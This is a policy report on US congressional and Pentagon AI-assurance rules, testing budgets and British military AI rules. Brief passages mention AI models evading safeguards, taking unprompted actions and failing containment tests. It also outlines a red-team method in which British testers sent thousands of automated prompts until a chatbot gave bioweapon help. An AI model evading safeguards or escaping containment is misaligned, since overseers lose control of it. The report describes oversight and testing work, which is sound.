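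Legislating on AI through the NDAA has drawbacks. The act sets policy but provides no money, which comes from separate appropriations acts. It is also so long that provisions can pass with little debate. Opponents of AI regulation can use it too. In 2025 lawmakers tried to override state AI laws through the NDAA but dropped the attempt shortly before the bill passed.

The House and Senate each write their own version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* sets out the House's steps. Subcommittees draft their parts, the chairman proposes a text called the "chairman's mark", and the full committee amends it at a meeting called a markup. The Rules Committee then sets the terms of debate, and the full House votes. Negotiators merge the House and Senate versions, and both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the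 President. A provision can disappear at any of these steps, so it matters how far it has advanced.

| Level | What had reached it by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Enacted | The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 |
| Passed by one chamber | The House bill for 2027, H.R. 8800 |
| Approved in committee | The Senate bill for 2027, S. 4784 |
| Introduced | The stand-alone bills on military AI and, formally, the December compromise |

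The compromise is much likelier to become law than the other bills at its level, because the negotiators have already settled its contents.

### What the 2026 act requires

President Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 (Public Law 119-60) on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it. Many are meant to speed up adoption, but five concern assurance.

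| Section | What the Pentagon has to do | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Form a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models | Team by 1 June 2026; framework by 1 June 2027; assessments of major systems by 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | Form a steering committee on advanced AI | Committee by 1 April 2026; report to Congress by 31 January 2027 |
| 1513 | Write a security framework for AI systems and apply it to contractors | Progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 |
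| 1534 | Form a task force on "sandboxes", isolated systems where staff can try out AI safely | Task force by 1 April 2026; briefing to Congress by 1 August 2026 |
| 1061 | Tell Congress when it waives the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon | Within 30 days of each waiver |

Section 1533 could give the Pentagon a single standard for judging AI models, which it has lacked. The section's assessment framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security and "compliance with ethical principles", and a team led by the CDAO must set the level of assessment according to the risk of each use. The mention of ethical principles may give the Pentagon's five principles of 2020 some basis in law, even if Hegseth rewrites the guidance based on them.

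Congress set no minimum scores. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, since a number fixed in law could soon be out of date and hard to change. But they would have liked Congress to explain vague terms such as "governance structures". They also worry about the schedule, because the first compulsory assessments are not due until two years after the act became law, and developers release new frontier models many times a year.

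The definition of a "major" system leaves a larger gap. It covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes those still in research or testing. The number of users is a poor guide to danger. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, easily qualifies. If 200 drone crews used the tank-finder, the Pentagon would not have to assess it by 2028, although its mistakes could kill people and most chatbot mistakes could not. However, the act calls for assessment by risk, so the team could choose to cover small systems too.

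Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to address insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering by adversaries, and to put the resulting security practices into its contracting rules or take similar action. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of these protections against the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI development. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy suggests how officials might strike that balance, since it declares that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues therefore think Congress will have to check that the Pentagon takes the security risks seriously.

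The steering committee under section 1535 has the broadest task. Led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it must propose a policy for evaluating and controlling advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. Its strategy must include technical and ethical safeguards that leave appropriate decisions to humans. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months, so it could meet just three or four times before its report is due. It dissolves at the end of 2027. Its busy members may leave the work to subordinates with less power to settle disagreements.

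Directive 3000.09, the weapons rule, lets the Deputy Secretary waive senior reviews indefinitely. Section 1061 partly fixes this weakness by requiring the Pentagon to give Congress an unclassified notice with its reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected length. The Pentagon does not have to send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected. Congress had already required yearly reports through 2029 on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. It had also required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, so the defence committees should know if Hegseth has revised it without publishing the new version.

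Five of the deadlines in the table passed between April and August 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met any of them. Basumallik and colleagues found no public information by 30 June showing whether the steering committee existed. That is weak evidence of a missed deadline, because the act does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. For most of the other provisions, the Pentagon has to inform only the congressional defence committees. Congress can therefore check on progress, but everyone else depends on what its members choose to disclose.

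### The Senate committee's rules of June 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the 2027 act on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it largely follows a bill that two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted their text into the draft. The committee's text keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail about what a weapon needs in order to meet it:

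- human operators can supervise it, and can intervene or stop it;
- a fail-safe mechanism allows manual control;
- operators receive enough data to monitor what it is doing;
- it keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- it complies with the law of armed conflict, treaties, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

Suppose a drone hunting tanks in a valley destroys an ambulance. Under the Senate text, investigators should be able to recover what the drone's camera recorded and why its software selected that vehicle. This would help close the traceability gap that Lugo and Davis found in the Pentagon's buying rules. For a machine-learning system, however, the recorded "logic" might be only an image, the label "tank" and a confidence score.

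Supervision is a harder question, because an enemy who jams the drone's radio also prevents its crew from stopping it. The committee does not seem to want to rule out such weapons. Liang describes the text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A drone that ended its attack when it lost contact might count as having a fail-safe, but a stricter reading would require a working link throughout the flight. The reading chosen would determine whether the weapon was useful in a war like the one in Ukraine.

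The committee would also write the directive's senior reviews into law and add criteria for testing. The operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", and are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". The criteria do not specify how many failures are acceptable. This would expand the role of the office, which currently has no vote in the senior reviews. The larger role would be hard to carry out because the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

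A new incident repository would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are usually more common than accidents. For example, five Army crews might each stop tank-finding software from marking an ambulance as a tank, and none of them might think to tell the Navy. Their combined reports would show a fault in the software before anyone had died from it.

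The nuclear provision, the clearest prohibition in the text, would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. The provision would go further than the policy statement in the 2025 act. However, it would not cover software that picks targets for nuclear weapons, and its wording does not seem to cover warning systems either.

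Other sections of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) provide for security standards for AI agents, an assessment of whether AI erodes soldiers' skills, and an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". A bill of materials is normally a list of components, so this one could help buyers find out what a supplier's model contains. The bill would also withhold some money until the Pentagon reported on its Software Acquisition Pathway and revised how it implements the pathway. It would also limit travel money for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees the CDAO. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and notes that the Senate's relies heavily on reporting duties and travel restrictions. Travel restrictions give officials a more personal reason to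 answer Congress than a deadline alone.

Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee's weapons rules did not directly address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still use them. They also suggest that such detailed rules could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to update them. That would reduce the risk of locking outdated rules into law, but it would also give up some of the permanence that makes a statute better than a directive.

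### From two bills to the December compromise

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). This version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would need procedures to identify which commanders or operators were responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the committee wanted to go further than the directive in one respect, by extending the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, which the directive's senior reviews can miss.

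Both bills met opposition that had little to do with AI. In mid-July Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version because they opposed the war in Iran. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), and most Democrats voted against it for the same reason. When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two bills in mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's.

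The compromise of 8 December is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It runs to 4,110 pages and includes the yearly intelligence authorisation, so it could set rules for the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Four sections in its title on research and testing concern assurance:

| Section | Subject | What it could add |
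|---|---|---|
| 212 | Deputy directors of the operational test office, and access to its annual reports | Possibly firmer leadership and more openness in the office |
| 217 | A repository of test facilities, and regional test hubs | Easier access to places where developers can test weapons |
| 218 | An alternative route through testing for selected programmes | A different process, whose rigour depends on the details |
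| 234 | A pilot programme using automated tools to protect the data of AI systems | Better security, but no evidence about accuracy |

Section 218 has the same heading as a section of the Senate committee's bill, so at least that part of the committee's work on testing seems to have survived. Section 217 is separate from the incident repository. The House Armed Services Committee described an earlier version as a catalogue of government, university and company facilities. The Army could use it to find somewhere foggy to test the tank-finder, but not to find out that the Navy's version had failed in fog.

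It is unclear whether the compromise keeps the Senate's rules on human supervision, targeting records and nuclear launch. They are not in its first two titles, on procurement and research, but this is weak evidence that they were dropped, because the Senate committee had put its AI rules in a much later part of its bill.

Congress had not enacted the compromise by 8 December, and the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day. Smith reported that the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a stopgap bill to keep the government open after 11 December, while the House was keeping the two separate. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

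### The stand-alone bills

Members of Congress also introduced several standalone bills on military AI in 2026. Most of their sponsors are Democrats, and none of the bills seems likely to pass on its own. They matter mainly as sources of text for the NDAA.

The most detailed on commercial models is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, from Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, it would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million with the Pentagon. The Pentagon would have 180 days to issue regulations requiring them to:

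- describe their security measures, and who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and training;
- disclose times when a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the issue is material;
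- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

The bill would give the Pentagon a right to information that it now gets only if its contracts provide for it. But the seven-day limit starts only once someone has found the problem to be material. If the company makes that judgment, it could spend a month deciding whether a model's odd behaviour was material and still report on time. The $100 million threshold would also exempt the small firm that makes the tank-finder. The bill would force large suppliers to disclose weaknesses, but in Vincent's account it does not bar the Pentagon from punishing them for doing so.

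The Senate committee's June text already had a section on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors", which closely matches the subject of the October bill. Its sponsors may have introduced the bill separately to draw attention to the section during the negotiations.

The other Senate bills appeared around June. Gillibrand's would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out. Mark Kelly wrote one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and the committee used substantial parts of it. Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff each proposed their own. Liang reports that the committee's text protects Americans from domestic surveillance less specifically than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Surveillance was one of the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

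In August 2026 Subramanyam called for a September committee markup of the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill, and for new language on "containment" (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The request followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Containment generally means keeping a model inside the systems its developers have chosen for it, and it had failed in several companies' tests that summer. It is unclear whether the markup took place. A containment rule would probably help the Pentagon indirectly, because developers would have to show that a model stays within its limits before the military gave it access to a network.

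### Objections from industry and replies from sponsors

In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sent the leaders of both armed services committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The objection most relevant to AI assurance concerns data rights. Both chambers' bills would presume that the government may use, for its own purposes, the technical data in whatever a contractor delivers. A contractor who wanted tighter limits would have to justify them with "clear and convincing evidence". The Chamber argues that the Pentagon already has rights to data developed with federal money and can negotiate to buy more. It warns that the change would upset the existing intellectual property system, and prefers a House proposal for mediation and an ombudsman.

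The Chamber has a point about incentives, because a firm that fears losing its trade secrets may decide not to sell to the military. But negotiation has evidently not given the Air Force enough information about its suppliers' models, and the proposals might not solve that problem either. Field groups them with "right-to-repair" legislation, which is mainly about letting the military maintain its own equipment. Field notes that the Senate version does not address how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers, so it might leave out the companies that build frontier models. A narrower duty to hand over test results and known failures would provide more of the information the military needs and expose fewer trade secrets.

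Both the Pentagon and companies have raised objections about speed. Gillibrand told Vincent that the department was deploying "incredibly powerful AI technology without commonsense guardrails", and that this could be catastrophic for national security. Banks defends the same bill as a way to stop insiders and foreign adversaries from stealing American technology. Both arguments support the same reporting duties, but Banks's may appeal more to Republicans who distrust AI regulation. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged negotiators to put strong safeguards in the 2027 act.

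### What the 2026 election changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

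The election will affect oversight first, because Democrats can conduct it without the President's signature or Republican votes. Committee chairs decide which hearings to hold and can usually issue subpoenas. The steering committee's report is due on 31 January, four weeks after the new Congress meets, and the framework for assessing AI models is due in June. If the Pentagon misses either date, Democratic chairs can summon the officials responsible. They could also ask to see the revised weapons directive and the presidential policy on AI in national security systems, both of which were due in September 2026.

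New law will take longer because the outgoing Congress will still decide the 2027 act if it finishes on time. The first NDAA that Democrats draft will then be the one for 2028, which would normally become law in December 2027. Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, is in line to lead it and could start from the rules he and Coons wrote. If Congress then gave the Pentagon a year to rewrite its weapons policy, as the House committee proposed in 2026, the Pentagon might not finish until a few weeks before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

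Republicans will also keep considerable power. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and in July the Democratic minority blocked even the defence bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which Democrats cannot reach alone. Trump has vowed to sign no other legislation until Congress sends him a bill tightening voter identification rules, although a bill he neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress is still in session.

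A veto threat is weaker against the NDAA than against a separate AI bill, because Trump would have to reject the whole act, including soldiers' pay and bonuses, to strike out a rule on targeting records. He vetoed the NDAA in December 2020 over other issues, and Congress overrode him nine days later with votes from both parties. Democrats therefore have the best chance with rules that many Republicans already accept, such as human supervision of weapons and the ban on AI nuclear launch, both of which a Republican-led committee approved in June. Stricter limits on domestic surveillance, which that committee left vaguer than several Democrats wanted, have much less Republican support.

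## Money and staff for AI assurance

For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for a group that develops autonomous weapons, but nearly all of that money depends on a bill that Congress is unlikely to pass. The Pentagon also requested $112 million for the operational test office, which independently checks weapons of every kind. That would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, a year after Hegseth removed most of its civilian posts.

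### What the budget shows

The Pentagon has no single budget line for AI assurance, so any estimate of the total has to combine separate figures. Most of the figures below come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the yearly list of its research, development and testing programmes. "Actual" is the closest of the three measures to the amount spent.

| Budget line ($ million) | 2025, actual | 2026, appropriated | 2027, requested | Staff |
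|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 | 45 civilian posts in January 2026, down from 126 |
| CDAO's Responsible AI work | 8.9 | None listed | None listed | 3 of 10 posts filled in February 2026 |
| Technology for testing weapons | 304.6 | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 | Not listed |
| DARPA, all research | 4,409.0 | 4,788.5 | 5,039.4 | Not listed |
| CAISI, National Science Foundation, Energy Department laboratories | In other budgets | In other budgets | In other budgets | In other budgets |
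| For comparison: Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | None listed | 225.9 | 54,599.7 | Not listed |

The Responsible AI money appears under the vague name "CDAO Activities". According to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, it pays for trials of a Responsible AI toolkit and for new tools to test AI's safety and performance. Officials are consolidating and realigning this funding, according to the same entry, so the blank funding figures after 2025 do not prove that they cut it to zero.

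DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, groups its work under broad headings such as "Warfighting Performance", which do not show how much of the $5 billion it spends on AI reliability. CAISI, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories get their money through other parts of the federal budget, so the Pentagon's figures understate the national effort.

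### The cuts to the operational test office

Hegseth ordered the reorganisation on 27 May 2025. In his memorandum, he described some of the office's work as "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

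Accounts of the cut differ because they start from different totals. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported a cut from 94 people to a target of 46, including military staff, or about half. GAO counted civilian posts, including vacant ones, which fell by about three-quarters, from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. The unit-by-unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 posts in January 2026, a small recovery, and the team that assesses cybersecurity had regained nine of its ten posts.

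The estimated saving of $300 million is hard to reconcile with the office's total budget, which was $349 million in 2025. It would have left less than $50 million. Congress appropriated almost as much in 2026, and even the 2027 request would save only $224 million compared with 2026. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth for the analysis behind the estimate. They wrote that by May the Pentagon had provided no justification for the reorganisation.

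The Pentagon's argument about speed deserves more weight. The services run their own operational tests, and people can also die because a weapon arrives a year late. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials said the cuts could get weapons to troops faster but risked losing independent oversight.

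The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight, so staff shortages do not explain the whole drop. The workload per person still rose. The office had 2.5 programmes for each filled civilian post before the cut, and would have had 3.8 in January 2026 even with all 45 posts filled.

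Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they had been assigned programmes outside their expertise. Breaking Defense reported gaps in electronic warfare, which matters for drones that an enemy may try to jam. Hegseth also ended contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that managed the office's test data. Staff lost access to the central data for about two months.

These numbers may understate the harm to AI assurance, because the office already had little involvement in many of the programmes likely to use AI. The Pentagon develops some weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and in February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. GAO raised concerns that the services might be using this route and other rapid prototyping to avoid operational testing.

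The Pentagon spread the proposed 2027 cut unevenly across the office's three budget lines:

- Operational testing would lose a third of its money, falling to $101.4 million.
- Live-fire testing, which checks how well crewed vehicles survive hits and how lethal munitions are, would fall by 90% to $11 million. A new $9 million line for live-fire testing appears in another account, so some of this work may have moved.
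- "Operational Test Activities and Analyses", which received $76.5 million in 2026, would get nothing.

The loss of the analysis money is probably the most serious for AI. HigherGov's *Operational Test Activities and Analyses* describes the programme's purpose as overseeing and modernising test methods across the department. Engineers have decades of experience in firing at armoured vehicles but far less in testing software whose behaviour changes with the weather or the latest update.

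The Pentagon still supports testing in general. Its 2027 request for test technology is more than twelve times the amount it recorded for 2025. Better test ranges and instruments would help developers discover, for example, that a system for finding tanks fails in fog. An independent office is still needed for cases where the developers know about such a failure and want to field the system anyway.

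### How Congress responded

In August 2025, senators questioned the nominee to lead the office about the cuts, but she dismissed their concerns, according to *The INSIDER daily digest* (Liang, 2025). Congress then required the Secretary, in section 904 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, to ensure that each year's budget request is "sufficient to enable the Director to fulfill the duties" set by law. The next request was two-thirds lower. Hegseth could argue that $112 million is sufficient for a smaller, more efficient office, since what counts as "sufficient" is a matter of judgment.

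Congress protected the office's funding in 2026, but in June a subcommittee of the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed cutting it by 62% for 2027, to $127.4 million. That was still $15 million more than the Pentagon wanted. The full committee approved the defence bill by 34 votes to 27 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). Congress had apparently not settled the final figure by early December.

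The August letter urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. It also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Its other complaint was that the office had lost the senior civilian deputies whose rank put it on "more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. Section 212 of the December compromise on the NDAA covers deputy directors and access to the reports, so negotiators seem to have taken up both complaints.

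### Assurance spending beside autonomy spending

In 2026 the operational test office received 1.49 times as much money as the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but under the 2027 request the group would receive 486 times as much as the office.

That ratio will probably never apply. About 98% of the group's request is "mandatory" money, which the Pentagon hoped Congress would provide through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. Senator Mitch McConnell said it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no third reconciliation bill, according to Defense Daily. Republicans lose control of both chambers in January, so a party-line bill would have to pass within weeks. Without that bill, the group's request shrinks to $1 billion, about nine times the test office's. The gap could widen again, because the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive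 conventional weapons to protect its spending on drones and autonomy, according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026).

The nine-to-one ratio does not measure how much the Pentagon spends on making autonomous weapons safe. Only part of the test office's money goes to AI, because the office also has to examine ships, aircraft and missiles. The autonomy group will presumably also spend some of its own money on testing.

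A narrower comparison avoids some of these problems. In 2025, three research budget lines bore the CDAO's name, totalling $349.5 million. The Responsible AI line made up 2.6% of that, though the CDAO's other lines may also have funded some testing.

### What the figures leave out

Classified programmes make up $58.7 billion, or 17%, of the 2027 research request. Some of that money surely pays for AI and for testing it, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

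Weapons programmes also pay for most of their own tests. Suppose each of the roughly 3,000 sightings of protected vehicles in the tank-finder's assurance case costs $2,000 for the aircraft, crew, test range and vehicle. Testing one claim about one system would then cost $6 million, two-thirds of the 2025 Responsible AI line. The Army would normally charge this to the tank-finder's own budget, where nobody would label it AI assurance. Total spending on AI assurance is therefore likely to be much larger than the visible amount.

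Companies' own spending does not appear either. A developer that tests a chatbot for dangerous behaviour saves the Pentagon some work, but has little reason to test the chatbot on military tasks such as convoy planning.

Budget labels also change. In 2026 the Army had three research budget lines with artificial intelligence in their names, totalling $68 million. It requested nothing under those names for 2027, but it has probably moved the work rather than stopped it.

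### A workforce the Pentagon has not defined

The Pentagon cannot say how many AI specialists it is short of, because it has not worked out which of its staff are AI specialists. In December 2023 GAO reported that the department had described the types of AI work its people do but had not made anyone responsible for the next steps, such as marking the relevant jobs in its personnel databases. GAO made three recommendations:

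- assign responsibility for defining and identifying the AI workforce;
- set a timeline for doing so;
- make the department's staffing plan consistent with its strategy, including the terms it uses.

The Pentagon partly agreed with all three recommendations. In August 2024 it promised to mark the jobs by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by March 2027, but said it would need more money to complete the marking. When GAO last updated the status of its recommendations, in September 2025, it had heard nothing further. It listed the staffing plan as partly addressed and all three recommendations as open. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 2026 date.

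Meanwhile, the Pentagon lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect on military readiness, according to *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026). Nobody can work out how many of those who left knew how to test AI until the Pentagon identifies which jobs involve that work.

### What $10 million could buy

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists from universities, companies and civil society which research on AI reliability and security should be funded first. The survey covered 105 areas, and the specialists rated those they knew about from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two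 years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying each one's average importance score by its average tractability score.

| Top five areas | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 |
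| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 |

The specialists considered eight other areas highly important but too hard to address with $10 million. Some were engineering problems, such as controlling access to models and securing their supply chains. The others involved understanding how a model reasons and extracting the knowledge stored in it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these need larger, multi-year programmes.

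The exact ranking means little, because most of the top areas had only three or four raters, although the monitoring of agents had nine. About one in ten invitees took part, and many invitees had published in the areas they were asked to rate, which gave them some reason to be optimistic. The answers also date from early 2025 and mainly concern language models, so they offer little guidance on systems that find tanks. It matters more that 52 of the 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and tractable.

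At the survey's figure of $10 million per area, funding all 105 areas would cost $1.05 billion over two years. That is less than 2% of the 2027 request for the autonomy group. Two years of Responsible AI funding at the 2025 level would not quite cover two areas.

### Money, talent or authority

Money is probably the main constraint on research. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argues that companies fix the faults customers notice and underinvest in basic research with no quick return. The proposal includes a research consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and a fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including the grants its fellows would manage. Kraprayoon, who also worked on the expert survey, thinks agencies already have the legal powers they need and could start by moving 5–10% of their existing AI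 research funds. But a programme funded this way would start smaller, and without dedicated money from Congress it might end when staff change.

In 2026 Congress appropriated only 4% less for the test office than its 2025 total, yet the office had about a third of its former civilian posts. GAO found that the staff cuts had limited the depth and breadth of its oversight. The cuts resulted from Hegseth's decision about how many people the office could employ, not from a shortage of appropriated money. The Responsible AI division also left most of its authorised posts empty.

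A shortage of skilled staff is also a constraint, and it takes longer to fix than a budget cut. Even if Congress voted to return $224 million to the office, that would not bring back an electronic warfare specialist who had taken another job. O'Brien and colleagues list a shortage of skilled researchers as an obstacle separate from funding. The Pentagon caused part of its own shortage by removing experienced testers while its use of AI was growing.

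Lack of authority therefore seems to be the main limit on independent testing at present. GAO raised two questions for Congress: whether the office's director has enough power to decide staffing and the rank of its leaders, and whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes. Money could become the tighter limit in 2027 if Congress approves a budget close to the Pentagon's request. Even if Congress restores the budget, Hegseth could keep the office at 45 posts unless Congress also gives the director control over hiring.

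## How other governments handle AI safety in defence and security

Britain has published more detailed rules for military AI than the Pentagon has. It also spends roughly nine times as much as the United States on a government institute that tests frontier models. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but its AI law does not apply to purely military systems. China makes companies register chatbots before offering them to the public, but it publishes little about how its armed forces test AI. None of these governments has a policy on military AI that passes all five tests drawn from nuclear surety, and the United States is ahead of most of them on autonomous weapons.

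### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute works to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, mainly by testing leading models before and after release and by funding research on making them safer. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the institute in November 2023, the same month the Biden administration announced its American counterpart. It is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

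The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes one of the tests. Four testers asked a chatbot how to make a biological weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The institute passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Its staff needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

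Like CAISI, the institute has no regulatory power, so it depends on companies' goodwill. That has worked fairly well so far. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get Claude Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Accounts differ on what else companies share. The institute reports "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Star reports that its researchers get no information about how companies train their top models. Both could be roughly right, since a company can discuss its methods in general without sharing the details.

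The institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The Star uses. CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth as much. The Star compares that $10 million with £360 million for the British institute, but the larger figure seems to cover several years, about five and a half at the current rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October without stating a period. Spread over four years, that would raise the yearly budget by almost half. CAISI has also been able to use other agencies' laboratories, so the budgets probably exaggerate the gap in what the two governments can test.

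The institute works with Britain's national security agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. But it concentrates on commercial models, and the Ministry of Defence checks the armed forces' own systems under separate rules.

### The tank-finder under British rules

The main rulebook is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. In it, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" a recommendation. JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff but, like a Pentagon directive, it is not a law, and the ministry can rewrite it. It covers everything from personnel software to weapons and leaves out only low-risk tools such as office assistants. One of its examples is object-detection software for surveillance, so the tank-finder would clearly come under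 it. The project team would have to:

1. define the operating context, such as daylight and clear air, and set performance targets for it;
2. define and demonstrate how the software responds to inputs outside its design that the team can reasonably expect, such as fog;
3. keep the data for training, testing and final verification separate;
4. assess the ethical risks, including harm to civilians, and get approval at the level the risk requires;
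5. give users enough information about the model to judge its risks;
6. keep managing those risks for as long as the system is in use.

The duty to deal with unexpected inputs is more specific than anything in the Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026. A British team that ignored fog would break the rule, even though an American team could meet its benchmarks on clear days alone. The ministry also requires teams to consider the targets for whatever method the AI replaces, so the tank-finder might have to do at least as well as the analysts who used to watch the video. But Britain has no agreed pass mark either. JSP 936 sets no scale of dependability, and the official who owns a risk judges whether the evidence is good enough.

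The level of approval a project needs depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The organisation running a low-rated project can approve it, while riskier projects go to department-wide committees. The most serious go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The weakness is that the rating assumes the planned safeguards will work. If the Army assumed that crews would catch nearly all of the tank-finder's wrong labels, the risk of attacking an ambulance might look moderate, and the decision would stay with the people who wanted the software. AI in weapons gets "special attention" under the policy, which should make such a rating harder to defend.

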